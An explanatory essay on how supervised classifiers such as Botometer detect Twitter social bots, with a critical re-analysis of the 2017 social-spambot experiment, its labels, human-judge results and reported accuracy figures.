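# Why supervised classifiers miss modern social bots

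## What is a social bot, and how does a classifier judge an account?

A social bot is a social media account that software controls, wholly or in part. Some are openly automated, such as the Twitter account @big_ben_clock, which tweets every hour in imitation of the clock in London. Others have a person's name, photograph and biography, and pass for people. Their operators use them to advertise products, inflate the follower counts of public figures, spread malicious links and make political messages look more popular than they are.

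In detection research, "social bot" usually means an account that poses as a person. The research deals mostly with these accounts because, as Cresci (2020) observed in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, openly automated accounts are easy to find. Nearly all of the work concerns Twitter (now X). Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, attribute this to data access, since Twitter let outsiders collect public data through its programming interface, while Facebook's interface provided too little. Rodič (2025) reviewed 49 publications in *Social Media Bot Detection Research* and found that Twitter was still the preferred network.

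The most common tool for detecting social bots is a supervised classifier, a program that learns from accounts already labelled "bot" or "human" and uses what it learned to label new ones. From 2017 onward, studies found that these classifiers labelled many newer bots as human. The newer bots may really resemble people, or the problem may be how researchers trained and tested the classifiers. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know how a classifier works.

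### An unsettled definition

*The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2016) defines a social bot as a computer algorithm that automatically produces content, interacts with humans on social media, and tries to emulate and possibly alter their behaviour. Later writers often repeat this definition, but almost every part of it is in dispute. *Social Bots: Human-Like by Means of Human Control?* (2017) treats it as slightly too narrow and widens it to include bots that a person partly steers. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) compares a range of definitions, only some of which include imitating a human user. Gorwa and Guilbeault found that security researchers wrote "socialbot" for a hostile account with a false identity, while social scientists wrote "social bot" for something broader. Journalists and some researchers have also used "bot" for accounts that a person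 runs by hand. *Exploring social bots* (2024) reports that there is still no definition that covers all the details.

The hardest cases are hybrid accounts, run partly by software and partly by a person. Many papers call them "cyborgs", usually defined as a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot". Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts*, put them in a separate class from humans and bots. Nobody has settled how much automation turns a bot-assisted human into a human-assisted bot. Gorwa and Guilbeault asked whether a person who schedules tweets with TweetDeck counts as a cyborg, and what to call a BBC account that tweets automatically under occasional human oversight. They also cited the 2017 British general election, when some people volunteered their real profiles to be automated for a political cause.

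A classifier with two labels must call each partly automated account either a bot or a human, and so must whoever evaluates the classifier. Many detectors count any such account as a bot, but an evaluator may label these hybrid accounts "human" because a person can answer messages. As Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, every hybrid account the detector flags then counts as a false alarm, even though the detector was right by its own definition. They would prefer a continuous scale of automation to a yes/no label. Ferrara and colleagues (2016) considered it impossible for any system that relies on account features to detect hybrid accounts.

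### From account name to bot score

Botometer is the best-known classifier of this kind. A team at Indiana University released it in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot, and five years later it was handling over 250,000 requests a day. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) and *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) describe how it works in enough detail to trace how it judges a single account.

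A user enters an account name. The service fetches from Twitter the account's profile, up to 200 of its most recent tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mention it. It then turns this material into features, which are measured properties of the account, each expressed as a number. The 2017 version computed 1,150 of them in six classes:

- the profile (the age of the account, the number of digits in its name, whether it kept the default picture)
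- the accounts with which it exchanges retweets and mentions
- the shape of the networks that those retweets and mentions form, along with the hashtags it uses together
- timing
- language, such as the proportion of verbs
- sentiment

A single kind of measurement can yield several features. Two hundred tweets have 199 gaps between them, and Botometer summarised these gaps in eight statistics, including the shortest gap, the mean, the standard deviation and the entropy (a measure of irregularity). The standard deviation is close to zero for a simple script that posts on the hour, because the gaps are almost equal, and much larger for a person who tweets in bursts and sleeps at night. This step turns the account into a row of 1,150 numbers, which is the classifier's only input. Varol and colleagues noted, for example, that the features captured things like the length and entropy of the tweets,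 but not their quality.

The row of numbers then goes to a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of yes/no questions about features, such as whether the account is less than 90 days old and, if so, whether more than four-fifths of its posts are retweets. Each answer leads to another question or to an end point marked "bot" or "human". During training, an algorithm builds the tree by choosing, at each step, the question that best separates the labelled bots from the labelled humans. A single tree tends to fit quirks of its training examples, so a random forest combines the results of many trees, each built from a different random sample of accounts and a random choice of features. Varol and colleagues used 100 trees. If 30 of them classify an account as a bot, its bot score is 0.30. Six further forests, each restricted to one class of features, produced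 subscores that gave some indication of what drove the overall score.

Users misread the score persistently. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, reported that many took a score of 0.3 to mean a 30% chance that the account was a bot, or that the account was 30% automated. It means neither. A higher score tells the user only that the classifier considers this account likelier to be a bot than an account with a lower one. In the version of May 2018 the team rescaled the displayed score to run from 0 to 5, partly to discourage the confusion, and added a separate figure that does estimate a probability. It follows from Bayes' rule, where *S* is the score:

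P(bot | *S*) = P(bot) × P(*S* | bot) / P(*S*)

P(bot) is the share of bots in the whole population, which the team set at 15% based on an earlier estimate by Varol and colleagues. Suppose a score is nine times as common among bots as among humans. If half of all accounts are bots, 90% of the accounts with that score are bots. If only 15% of all accounts are bots, the figure drops to about 61%.

Anyone who wants to count or remove bots still has to choose a threshold and label every account that scores above it a bot. Varol and colleagues tried a series of thresholds on labelled accounts and kept the most accurate. Even that threshold misclassified 15% of the humans in their extended dataset as bots and 11% of the bots as humans. A higher threshold would have misclassified fewer humans but missed more bots.

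Later versions added training data and more features, which numbered 1,209 by 2018. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) describes a version 4 that combines several specialised classifiers.

### Where the labels come from

A supervised classifier needs thousands of accounts already labelled as human or bot. No register of bots exists, so the obvious way to get labels is to have people look at the accounts. Varol and colleagues drew 3,000 accounts, 300 from each tenth of the range of bot scores, and with the help of four volunteers marked them "human", "bot" or "undecided" from their public profiles. The annotators worked from examples, without precise instructions, and spent a little over half a minute on each account. When two of them labelled the same account, they agreed 75% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa,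 a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41. Varol and colleagues took this as grounds for confidence in the labels, which seems too favourable a reading.

Researchers can also obtain labeled bots by baiting or buying them. *Seven Months with the Devils* (Lee, Eoff and Caverlee, 2011) reported on honeypots, accounts that researchers set up as bait. The honeypots posted gibberish that no human would want to read, so whatever followed them was presumably a bot that followed strangers at random. BotOrNot's first training data consisted of about 15,000 bots from this collection and 16,000 human accounts. *Fame for sale* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2015) studied fake followers, accounts that exist only to inflate somebody's follower count. In April 2013, members of the same group bought 3,351 of them from three online shops. Because these accounts were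 sold as fake followers, their labels are about as reliable as any in this field.

Links can also reveal bots. Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues assembled more than 1.5 million bots from some twenty sources in *LOBO* (2018). Over 500,000 of them were "Bursty Bots", which had lured users to blacklisted websites. Each of these accounts sent a few tweets with disguised links just after its creation and then never tweeted again. DeBot, a separate detection program, had labelled another 700,000 accounts in the collection, so any mistakes it made carry over to their labels.

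Training a classifier also requires accounts labeled as human. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, sent a simple question to random Twitter users and kept the 3,474 who replied, after checking the replies by hand. Echeverría and colleagues assumed that real people seldom follow bots, so they started with one real user, collected the accounts that user followed, then the accounts those followed, and within four steps had over a million.

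Each of these methods finds a certain kind of account. A honeypot attracts bots that follow accounts indiscriminately, and annotators pick out bots that look automated. Varol and colleagues acknowledged that bots good enough to fool the annotators may therefore have been labeled "human" in their data.

### Measures of success

Echeverría and colleagues published the raw counts for one of their classifiers, tested on 62,667 accounts of which about half were bots.

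| | Classifier's label: bot | Classifier's label: human |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual bots** | 30,152 | 1,010 |
| **Actual humans** | 344 | 31,161 |

Recall is the share of actual bots that the classifier labels as bots, which is 30,152 out of 31,162, or 96.8%. Specificity is the share of humans that it labels as human, 31,161 out of 31,505, or 98.9%. Precision is the share of accounts labelled as bots that really are bots, 30,152 out of 30,496, or 98.9%. Precision depends on the mix of accounts as well as on the classifier, and would be lower in a population with a smaller share of bots.

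The F-measure combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 97.8%. The F-measure is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, a detector that never labels a human as a bot but finds only one bot in ten has perfect precision and an F-measure of 18%.

These measures all require a threshold. Papers on Botometer more often report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. BotOrNot had an AUC of 0.95.

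Any such number depends on which accounts go into the test. Researchers usually split the labelled accounts at random, training the classifier on most of them and testing it on the rest. In cross-validation, they repeat this with a different portion set aside each time. The test accounts are new to the classifier, but the training data may include very similar ones. If one operator made a thousand bots with one script, a random 70/30 split puts about 700 of them into the training data and 300 into the test.

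In a held-out test, researchers exclude a whole type of bot, or a whole dataset, from training. Echeverría and colleagues called their version "leave one botnet out". To test on the Bursty Bots, they trained a classifier on human accounts and all the other bots, then ran it on the Bursty Bots alone. Because the test set contains no humans, it measures only recall. They proposed the test as a proxy for performance on undiscovered bots, which nobody can measure directly.

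Varol and colleagues had run a similar, smaller test. Their model, trained on the honeypot accounts, reached an AUC of 0.95 in cross-validation and 0.85 on the 3,000 accounts they had annotated more recently. The two collections differ both in age and in how they were labeled, so the drop alone does not show that bots had changed. Davis and colleagues had already warned that 0.95 was probably too high, given the age of the training data.

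### The assumption behind the method

Botometer and similar classifiers judge each account separately. According to Cresci, this approach assumes that bots and humans are clearly separable and that every malicious account has individual features that distinguish it from a legitimate one. For Botometer, this means that a bot's row of numbers must differ somewhere from a human's. If the rows are alike, more decision trees or a better threshold will not help, and the remaining option is to compare accounts with one another for signs that they act together.

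Cresci concluded that the assumption no longer holds, partly because existing classifiers mistook many carefully disguised bots for people in the 2017 experiment. But a classifier can miss a bot for other reasons. Its training data may have contained nothing similar, and a few dozen examples could fix that. Or the label may be wrong, and the "bot" is a hybrid account or a person. A table of results records all these cases the same way, as actual bots classified as human.

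## What did the 2017 Twitter experiment find?

*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* provides the best-known evidence that classifiers mistake newer bots for people. In it, Cresci and colleagues described what they considered a new kind of bot, the social spambot, which has a full profile and real followers, usually posts harmless messages, and occasionally promotes something. They checked how many of these bots Twitter had removed, paid people to judge them by eye, and ran existing detection programs on them. They concluded that Twitter, the human judges and most of the programs all failed to detect them accurately.

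The separate results varied widely. BotOrNot, the early version of Botometer, recognised 95% of the bots in one group but 21% in another.

### The accounts in the experiment

The team first found social spambots during a mayoral election in Rome. The team dates the election to 2014, but Rome voted in May and June 2013. One of the runners-up had hired a social media marketing firm, which used almost 1,000 automated accounts to publicise his policies. Each account had a stolen photograph and an invented biography and location. The accounts posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotations from famous people, songs and YouTube videos, and dozens of real users replied to the quotations, apparently hoping for a conversation. But whenever the candidate tweeted, all the accounts retweeted him within a few minutes.

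Cresci and colleagues' finding that these accounts were "similar to genuine ones in every way" is a little too strong. Figures in the team's companion paper, *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017), work out at an average of about 4,070 followers for each Rome bot and 1,360 for each genuine account. The Rome bots also followed about 4,060 accounts each, compared with 620 for the genuine ones. The Rome bots were therefore not typical users, although these averages would not identify any single bot, because many real people have thousands of followers.

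Another 3,457 accounts spent several months promoting the hashtag #TALNTS, which belonged to a mobile app for finding and hiring writers, photographers and musicians. Nearly all their tweets were harmless, but occasionally an account addressed a real user by name and suggested buying the VIP version of the app. The remaining 464 social spambots advertised products on Amazon by posting links to them among many harmless tweets.

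To label the accounts, the team gathered every account that had retweeted the candidate, used the hashtag or posted the suspicious Amazon links. They then compared the accounts' timelines and looked for ones that were too similar. They certified 50% of the candidate's retweeters, 94.5% of the hashtag's users and 89% of the accounts that posted the links as bots. Annotators usually look at accounts one at a time, and the team believed this would have missed most of the social spambots.

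The labels rest on information that the human judges and most of the classifiers did not have. This is a strength of the design, since a bot that looks perfectly human on its own can still be labeled correctly. But the design also risks mislabeling accounts that only resemble bots. A loyal supporter who retweeted the candidate at every opportunity would have looked much like a bot, and so would a hybrid account whose owner had lent it to the campaign.

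*Social Fingerprinting* gives some idea of how reliable the labels are. Two postgraduate students annotated the Rome and Amazon accounts, and a doctoral student settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.824 for the Rome accounts and only 0.351 for the Amazon accounts. The Amazon figure is low partly because two annotators who each call 89% of the accounts bots would agree on 80% of them by chance. If both annotators did so, a kappa of 0.351 corresponds to agreement on about 87% of the accounts, compared with about 91% for Rome.

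For comparison, the experiment also included the 3,474 genuine accounts whose owners had answered a question from the team, and several kinds of older or simpler bot:

- 1,000 spammers that posted links to malicious websites, taken from the training data of Chao Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2013), in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*
- 100 bots that promised users a cash prize and linked to a scam
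- 1,561 bots that tweeted job offers over and over
- 3,351 fake followers that the team had bought online

No group of older bots went through the whole experiment. The results for human judges include only one of the older groups, the job-offer bots, and the check on what Twitter had removed includes only the other three. The benchmark of detection programs contained no older bots.

### Which accounts did Twitter remove?

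The team left the accounts alone for years and then looked each one up through Twitter's programming interface. Twitter returned different error codes for accounts it had suspended and accounts their owners had deleted. The team assumed that Twitter would soon remove the bots it could easily recognise.

| Group | Average year of creation | Accounts checked | Suspended by Twitter | Deleted by owner | Still active |
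|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome bots | 2012 | 994 | 46 | 2 | 95.2% |
| Talnts bots | 2014 | 3,457 | 134 | 1 | 96.1% |
| Amazon bots | 2011 | 467 | 0 | 2 | 99.6% |
| Malicious-link spammers | 2009 | 1,000 | 86 | 25 | 88.9% |
| Prize-scam bots | 2014 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Fake followers | 2012 | 3,351 | 2,462 | 38 | 25.4% |
| Genuine accounts | 2011 | 3,474 | 6 | 115 | 96.5% |

Almost all the social spambots survived, while Twitter had suspended most of the fake followers and all but one of the prize-scam bots. But the malicious-link spammers, the oldest accounts in the table, survived nearly as well as the social spambots, a difference Cresci and colleagues called marginal.

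In his 2020 survey, Cresci reported that platforms removed only 5% of newer bots but 60% of older ones. The rows of the table add up to similar totals. Of the 4,918 social spambots, 185 were gone (3.8%), compared with 2,710 of the 4,451 older bots (61%). But 2,500 of those 2,710 were fake followers. Excluding fake followers, 210 of the 1,100 older bots were gone (19%), and nearly half of those 210 came from the prize-scam group, which had only 100 members.

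The 60% therefore depends mostly on how many fake followers the team happened to buy. Different proportions of the same three groups could have produced any figure from 11% to 99%. Fake followers are also an odd standard for bots that have to pass as people, because fake followers don't need to post or talk to anyone. In the original paper, Cresci and colleagues called them a "weak baseline".

The labels "newer" and "older" are also misleading, because they refer to the bots' design rather than the age of their accounts. The average Amazon bot account was created in 2011, earlier than the average fake follower and three years earlier than the average prize-scam bot. The survey dates the arrival of the new wave to 2016, but *BotShape* (2023), which used the same data, lists no tweets by the social spambots after May 2014.

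The social spambots were about as likely to survive as the genuine accounts, but Twitter had suspended 180 of the 185 missing social spambots, whereas owners had deleted 115 of the 121 missing genuine accounts. Overall, Twitter suspended 3.7% of the social spambots and 0.2% of the genuine accounts. The difference from genuine accounts was statistically significant for the Rome and Talnts bots. The Amazon bots were the only group with no suspensions.

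Suspension is an indirect measure of how recognisable a bot is. Twitter may overlook a bot, or it may notice one and leave it alone because it does little harm. For example, Twitter had left 889 of 1,000 malicious-link spammers active, but Chao Yang and colleagues had built a classifier that detected about 85% of such accounts in their own tests. So a group can survive on the platform for years and still be easy for a classifier to find, as was also true of the Amazon bots.

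Enforcement also changes over time. Twitter reported that its systems identified 3.2 million potentially spammy or automated accounts a week in September 2017, and nearly 10 million a week in May 2018. A check made a year or two later might have found quite different survival rates for the same bots.

### How well did human judges do?

For the next test, Cresci and colleagues recruited Twitter users through CrowdFlower, a website where people did small tasks for pay, and paid them ten cents for every five accounts. Three contributors classified each account as "spambot", "genuine" or "unable to classify", and the majority decided. In total, 247 contributors from 42 countries gave 13,284 answers about 4,428 accounts. The team later dropped 142 accounts that had disappeared or become private.

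The contributors correctly labelled 1,267 of 1,377 genuine accounts (92%) and 1,385 of 1,516 traditional spambots (91%). They recognised only 328 of 1,393 social spambots (24%).

The contributors labelled 24% of the social spambots and 8% of the genuine accounts as bots, so they could distinguish between them to some extent. Cresci later wrote that people could tell newer bots from legitimate users only 24% of the time, which sounds worse than a coin toss. But that figure is recall, the share of bots labelled correctly, and it leaves out the false alarms. A coin toss would have labelled about half the bots correctly, but also about half the humans incorrectly.

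The contributors' success varied between groups of bots. Cresci and colleagues report that contributors recognised 8% of the Rome bots and 51% of the Amazon bots. The totals imply that they recognised about 17% of the Talnts bots, or some 86 out of 500. Contributors labelled Rome bots as spambots exactly as often as they did genuine accounts, so their answers did not help distinguish the two.

The way the team chose its contributors affects the comparison with traditional spambots. It mixed in 25 test questions and counted only the answers of people who got more than 70% of them right. The test accounts were deliberately easy: malicious-link spammers, genuine accounts, and accounts that were suspended, deleted or private. This selection shows that people who can spot a traditional spambot still miss social spambots, which Cresci and colleagues regard as an advantage. But it screened out people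 who did badly on traditional spambots and genuine accounts, and not those who did badly on social spambots. The 91% and 92% are partly a result of this, and the gap between 91% and 24% would probably be smaller among ordinary Twitter users.

The traditional spambots in this test were also particularly easy to spot, since all of them were job-offer bots. An account that tweets one vacancy after another does little to look like a private person's. The contributors did not have to judge the fake followers, and the malicious-link spammers appeared only in the test questions. The 91% therefore covers only one simple kind of older bot.

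The paper also contains a mistaken conclusion about agreement. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several judges beyond what chance would produce, was 0.007 for the traditional spambots and 0.186 for the social spambots. Cresci and colleagues inferred that contributors rarely agreed about traditional spambots and agreed more when they were wrong about social ones. But kappa can be close to zero even when people agree most of the time. Suppose each contributor independently recognises 82% of the traditional spambots. Two contributors then give the same answer for about 70% of the accounts, and a majority of three is right about 91% of the time, as in the experiment. Kappa is still zero, because independent answers would produce exactly that much agreement. Kappa depends on whether judges pick out the same accounts, and in a group made up entirely of similar bots, there may be no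 accounts that stand out.

Other tests of human judgement have had different results. *Computational Propaganda Theory and Bot Detection System* (2024), a literature review, cites an experiment in which 656 people judged 20 profiles and identified bots with 71% accuracy. They were more likely to misjudge conservative bots than liberal ones. It makes little sense to look for a single rate at which people recognise bots, since one set of contributors recognised 8% of the bots from Rome and 51% of those that advertised on Amazon.

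### How well did the classifiers do?

In the last test, Cresci and colleagues ran several detection programs on two sets of accounts. One set contained Rome bots and genuine accounts, and the other contained Amazon bots and genuine accounts. They left out the Talnts bots, which made up 70% of all the social spambots.

Two of the programs were supervised classifiers that judged each account separately. The first was BotOrNot, whose developers had warned in a footnote to *The Rise of Social Bots* that it might be less accurate on bots newer and more sophisticated than those in its 2011 training data. The experiment partly tested that warning. The team rebuilt the second classifier, by Chao Yang and colleagues, from its published description and trained it on the original data.

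Chao Yang and colleagues had designed their classifier for spammers already trying to avoid detection. They had found that spammers bought followers to look popular, mixed ordinary tweets with their spam, and used software to reword the same message hundreds of times. Ten of the 18 features were therefore new, most of them meant to be harder to manipulate. One was the share of tweets that an account sent through Twitter's programming interface instead of its website, since posting by hand would take a spammer with many accounts a long time. Others described the accounts that a user followed, which a spammer has little control over.

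The fairest way to compare the results is to look at how often each judge called the bots, and the genuine accounts, bots.

| Share labelled "bot" | Rome bots | Amazon bots | Genuine accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 8.0% | 50.9% | 8.0% |
| BotOrNot | 20.8% | 95.0% | 8.2% |
| Classifier of Chao Yang and colleagues | 17.0% | 40.9% | 14.0% with the Rome bots, 15.2% with the Amazon bots |

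The first two columns show recall, and the last shows the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity). A judge who could not tell bots from people at all would have the same figure in every column.

Both classifiers missed most of the Rome bots. The one by Chao Yang and colleagues flagged 17% of them as bots, but it also flagged 14% of the genuine accounts, so its labels were nearly useless. BotOrNot did somewhat better than chance but still missed four out of five bots. In the same benchmark, two methods that compare accounts with one another found 94% and 97% of the Rome bots.

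The older of the two classifiers missed 59% of the Amazon bots, more than the human contributors did. The other, BotOrNot, missed 5%.

#### Why the reported accuracy is misleading

Cresci and colleagues also report accuracy, the share of all accounts that a program labels correctly. On the set with the Rome bots, accuracy was 0.734 for BotOrNot and 0.506 for the classifier of Chao Yang and colleagues. Most of this difference comes from the mix of accounts, so it overstates how much better BotOrNot was.

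Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the share of bots (*p*) and of humans (1 − *p*):

accuracy = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × specificity

According to the paper, half the accounts in each set were bots. But from BotOrNot's recall of 0.208, specificity of 0.918 and accuracy of 0.734, we can calculate that only about 26% of the accounts it judged were bots. The reported precision of 0.471 is consistent with that share. By the same calculation, bots also made up about 26% of the accounts that the human contributors judged.

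The classifier of Chao Yang and colleagues, by contrast, was tested on an even mix, with 991 Rome bots, of which it missed 822, and 942 genuine accounts. The team had already published these counts in *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2016). On an even mix, BotOrNot's accuracy would have been 0.56, not much above the 0.51 of Yang's classifier. On the mix used to test BotOrNot, labeling every account human would have given an accuracy of 0.74, slightly better than BotOrNot's.

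The results for the Amazon bots contain another mistake. The paper reports a recall of 0.950, a specificity of 0.981 and an accuracy of 0.922 for BotOrNot. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity, so it cannot be lower than both. The specificity is probably a misprint for 0.918, the value in the test with the Rome bots. That would be consistent with the other figures and would mean that about 13% of the accounts were bots. The table above uses the corrected value.

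The figures for Twitter are also inconsistent. The benchmark lists its recall on the Rome bots as 0.094, about twice the 4.6% that Twitter had suspended according to the survival check. None of these problems changes the main result, since recall does not depend on the mix of bots and genuine accounts. But because of them, readers should ignore the accuracy, precision and F-measure when comparing programs.

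#### What could explain the failures?

In the 2017 experiment, the classifier of Chao Yang and colleagues missed more bots than in its developers' tests and also wrongly flagged more genuine accounts. It flagged 14% to 15% of the genuine accounts, while in the earlier tests it had flagged 0.4% in its usual setting and about 5% when half the training accounts were spammers. If the social spambots imitated people better, that could explain the missed bots, but it should not have caused more false alarms. The classifier carried over badly to the new data as a whole, perhaps because these users differed from the ones in its training data, or because the rebuilt version did not quite match the original.

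The classifier's training data are a likely reason it missed these bots. Chao Yang and colleagues had counted an account as a spammer only if it posted links to malicious or phishing sites, and had deliberately left out ordinary advertisers. The data contained no labelled examples of advertisers like the Amazon bots or of accounts promoting a politician, as the Rome bots did.

Language may partly explain BotOrNot's poor result on the Rome bots. Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues on the Botometer team explained in 2019 that some of its features assume English text, and that users should judge accounts in other languages by a separate score that omits those features. Some of the Rome bots' activity consisted of retweeting an Italian politician. The 2017 paper does not specify which score its team used, so it is hard to know how much language mattered.

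The paper reports neither the AUC nor the threshold for labeling an account a bot. A lower threshold would have caught more of the Rome bots but also raised more false alarms. The AUC would have shown whether BotOrNot at least ranked the Rome bots above most people, and we could have compared it with the 0.95 that BotOrNot's developers had reported on their own data.

Later scores on the same accounts cannot settle the matter because Botometer's training data have included the 2017 dataset since May 2018, according to Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues. The dataset has also shrunk, from 10,894 bots and 3,474 humans in their paper to 7,049 and 2,764 in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (2019), from the same team.

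*Twitter Bot Detection Using Bidirectional Long Short-term Memory Neural Networks* (2020) later described a supervised classifier that reads only the text of tweets and learned from examples in this dataset. On the set with the Rome bots, its recall was higher than the 0.972 reached by the best program in the 2017 benchmark. The Rome bots' tweets therefore differed detectably from those of genuine accounts, even though BotOrNot and the human contributors had mostly missed the difference.

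#### A failure on some bots

Other researchers usually describe the experiment as a general failure of detection. Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues wrote that it showed that neither humans nor supervised algorithms could identify social spambots, although their own program had found nearly all the Amazon ones. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) says the dataset was the first to reveal how much worse older classifiers performed on social spambots.

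Supervised classifiers did miss the Rome bots, and the failure was severe. The benchmark left out the Talnts bots, so nobody knows whether the classifiers would miss them too. The classifier by Chao Yang and colleagues missed the Amazon bots, but BotOrNot missed only 5% of them and mislabelled about 8% of the genuine accounts. On the labelled accounts that BotOrNot's developers used to choose their threshold, it missed 11% of the bots and mislabelled 15% of the genuine accounts. BotOrNot detected the Amazon bots by looking at one account at a time, even though they had carefully made profiles, hid their advertisements among harmless tweets and fooled human judges about half the time.

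## Are newer bots closer to human accounts than to older bots?

In his 2020 survey, Cresci concluded that newer bots resemble the accounts of real people more than they resemble older bots. If this is true in general, supervised classifiers trained on labelled human accounts and older bots would probably mistake many new bots for humans, because the new bots' features would be closer to those of the human accounts.

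Neither the survey nor the 2017 experiment directly measured whether newer bots are closer to human accounts than to older bots. The closest studies found that bots resemble people in some respects, such as the time between their tweets, and differ from them in others. The evidence supports claims about particular bots and features, but not about newer bots in general.

### Three waves of bots

Cresci's survey divides the history of social bots into three waves. Bots of the first wave, up to about 2011, had few connections and little personal information, and were obviously automated. Those of the second wave had more detailed profiles and more followers, and no longer sent the same message over and over, but they often followed one another and so formed recognisable clusters. Cresci describes bots of the third wave, which he dates from 2016, as closer to humans than to other bots. They have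 stolen names and photographs and many real followers, and they scatter a few malicious messages among many neutral ones.

His main source for the second wave is Chao Yang and colleagues, who identified 2,060 spammers among nearly 500,000 Twitter accounts. They rebuilt four earlier detectors and tested them on these accounts. The best missed about a quarter of the spammers, and the worst about 40%. The missed spammers were more like the full set of accounts than the full set of spammers in their number of followers and in the ratio of accounts they followed to followers.

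This is an early version of the claim that newer bots resemble human accounts, made about bots of the second wave. The result was almost inevitable because all four detectors used follower counts in some form, so the spammers they missed tended to have ordinary follower counts. The comparison shows how some spammers got past the detectors, but it isn't evidence that spammers in general had become more like people.

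This sort of imitation was also cheap. Chao Yang and colleagues found websites that sold a thousand followers for between $5 and $49.

The waves overlap in time more than Cresci's dates suggest. The second-wave spammers that Chao Yang and colleagues used as training data opened their accounts in 2009 on average, during the first wave. Operators also kept using simple designs after more elaborate ones appeared. In the 2017 experiment, one group of simple job-offer bots dated from 2013 on average, later than the more elaborate Rome and Amazon bots. So, as in that experiment, "newer" in the claim that newer bots resemble human accounts has to mean a later design.

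"Older" is just as imprecise, because the 2017 paper's "traditional spambots" include both the second-wave spammers and bots that made no effort to look human.

### The narrower claim of 2017

In the 2017 paper, Cresci and colleagues wrote that social spambots seemed closer to genuine accounts than to traditional spambots "with regards to Twitter suspensions". The similar sentence in the survey leaves out this important qualification.

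Even the narrower claim depends on which bots we compare. Twitter had suspended 4.6% of the Rome bots, 0.2% of the genuine accounts and 8.6% of the malicious-link spammers, so the Rome bots' suspension rate was slightly closer to that of these older bots than to that of the genuine accounts. By the share of accounts still active, the Rome bots were much closer to the genuine accounts, because real people had deleted some of theirs. They were also far closer to the genuine accounts than to the prize-scam bots, nearly all of which Twitter had suspended.

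Cresci's survey also cites the poor results of the human judges and of Chao Yang's classifier as evidence that newer bots are closer to human accounts than to older bots. But all of this evidence shows only that people or classifiers failed to pick out the bots. They may have failed because the bots resemble human accounts, or because the training data lacked similar bots. Inferring the resemblance from the failures and then using it to explain them would be circular.

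Cresci also says that many accounts now mix automation with human control, which would make newer bots look more like human accounts. This is plausible, but it changes the meaning of the claim. If a person writes some of an account's posts, those posts are human and don't show that the software is good at imitating people.

### What would a direct test look like?

A direct test would begin with a fixed list of features, put on a common scale so that those with large values, such as follower counts, don't outweigh the others. We would then measure each newer bot's distance to human accounts and to older bots. If most newer bots were closer to the humans, the claim would hold for that list of features.

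Here is an example with invented numbers. Each feature runs from 0 to 10, and both bots are supporters of the same political candidate.

| | Followers | Share of repeated posts | Delay before retweeting the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Older bot | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Newer bot | 5 | 2 | 1 |

With only the first two features, the newer bot is very close to the human:

distance to the human = √((5 − 5)² + (2 − 1)²) = 1

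distance to the older bot = √((5 − 2)² + (2 − 8)²) ≈ 6.7

Now we add the delay. Both bots retweet the candidate almost at once, while the human takes much longer. The distance between the two bots stays at 6.7, but the distance from the newer bot to the human rises to √(0² + 1² + 7²) ≈ 7.1, so the newer bot is now closer to the older bot than to the human. This result depends on the scale. If we gave the delay half as much weight, the distance to the human would drop to 3.6, and the newer bot would again be closer to the human.

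The bot was the same in each of these calculations, so researchers need to choose the features and their scales before looking at the results, and explain the choice. *Investigating the difference between trolls social bots and humans on Twitter* partly does this. It compares humans, social bots and state-backed trolls on 99 features, and ties each feature to one of three traits: credibility, initiative and adaptability.

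The comparison also depends on how easily a bot's operator can change the features it uses. Chao Yang and colleagues defined a feature's robustness as the cost to a spammer of evading it minus the spammer's profit. They rated the numbers of followers and tweets as low in robustness, since a spammer can buy followers and automate tweets. They rated account age and two measures of an account's position in the follower network as high. A test made up mostly of features that are easy to change would tend to place bots near people.

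Some features only partly separate spammers from ordinary accounts. For about 70% of the spammers in the data, fewer than a fifth of the accounts they followed also followed them back. The same was true of about half of all accounts, including many ordinary ones.

#### Why closeness to humans may mean little

A bot can be closer to humans than to older bots and still be easy to detect. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020) found in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* that human accounts had fairly consistent characteristics across datasets, while bots varied much more. Suppose one type of bot differs from a typical human only in its number of followers, by 10 units, and another differs only in how often it posts, also by 10 units. The two types are √(10² + 10²), or about 14, units apart, so each is closer to the human than to the other, although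 both are far from human.

To test this directly, we would have to check whether older types of bot, such as fake followers and job-offer bots, are also closer to humans than to each other. If they are, the same result for newer bots wouldn't show that anything had changed.

#### A rough comparison with published figures

The 2017 paper lists the number of accounts and tweets in each group, which is enough for a crude version of the test using one feature, the average number of tweets per account.

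| Group | Tweets per account |
|---|---|
| Genuine accounts | 2,411 |
| Rome bots | 1,625 |
| Amazon bots | 3,057 |
| Talnts bots | 124 |
| Malicious-link spammers | 145 |
| Prize-scam bots | 750 |
| Job-offer bots, first group | 13,383 |
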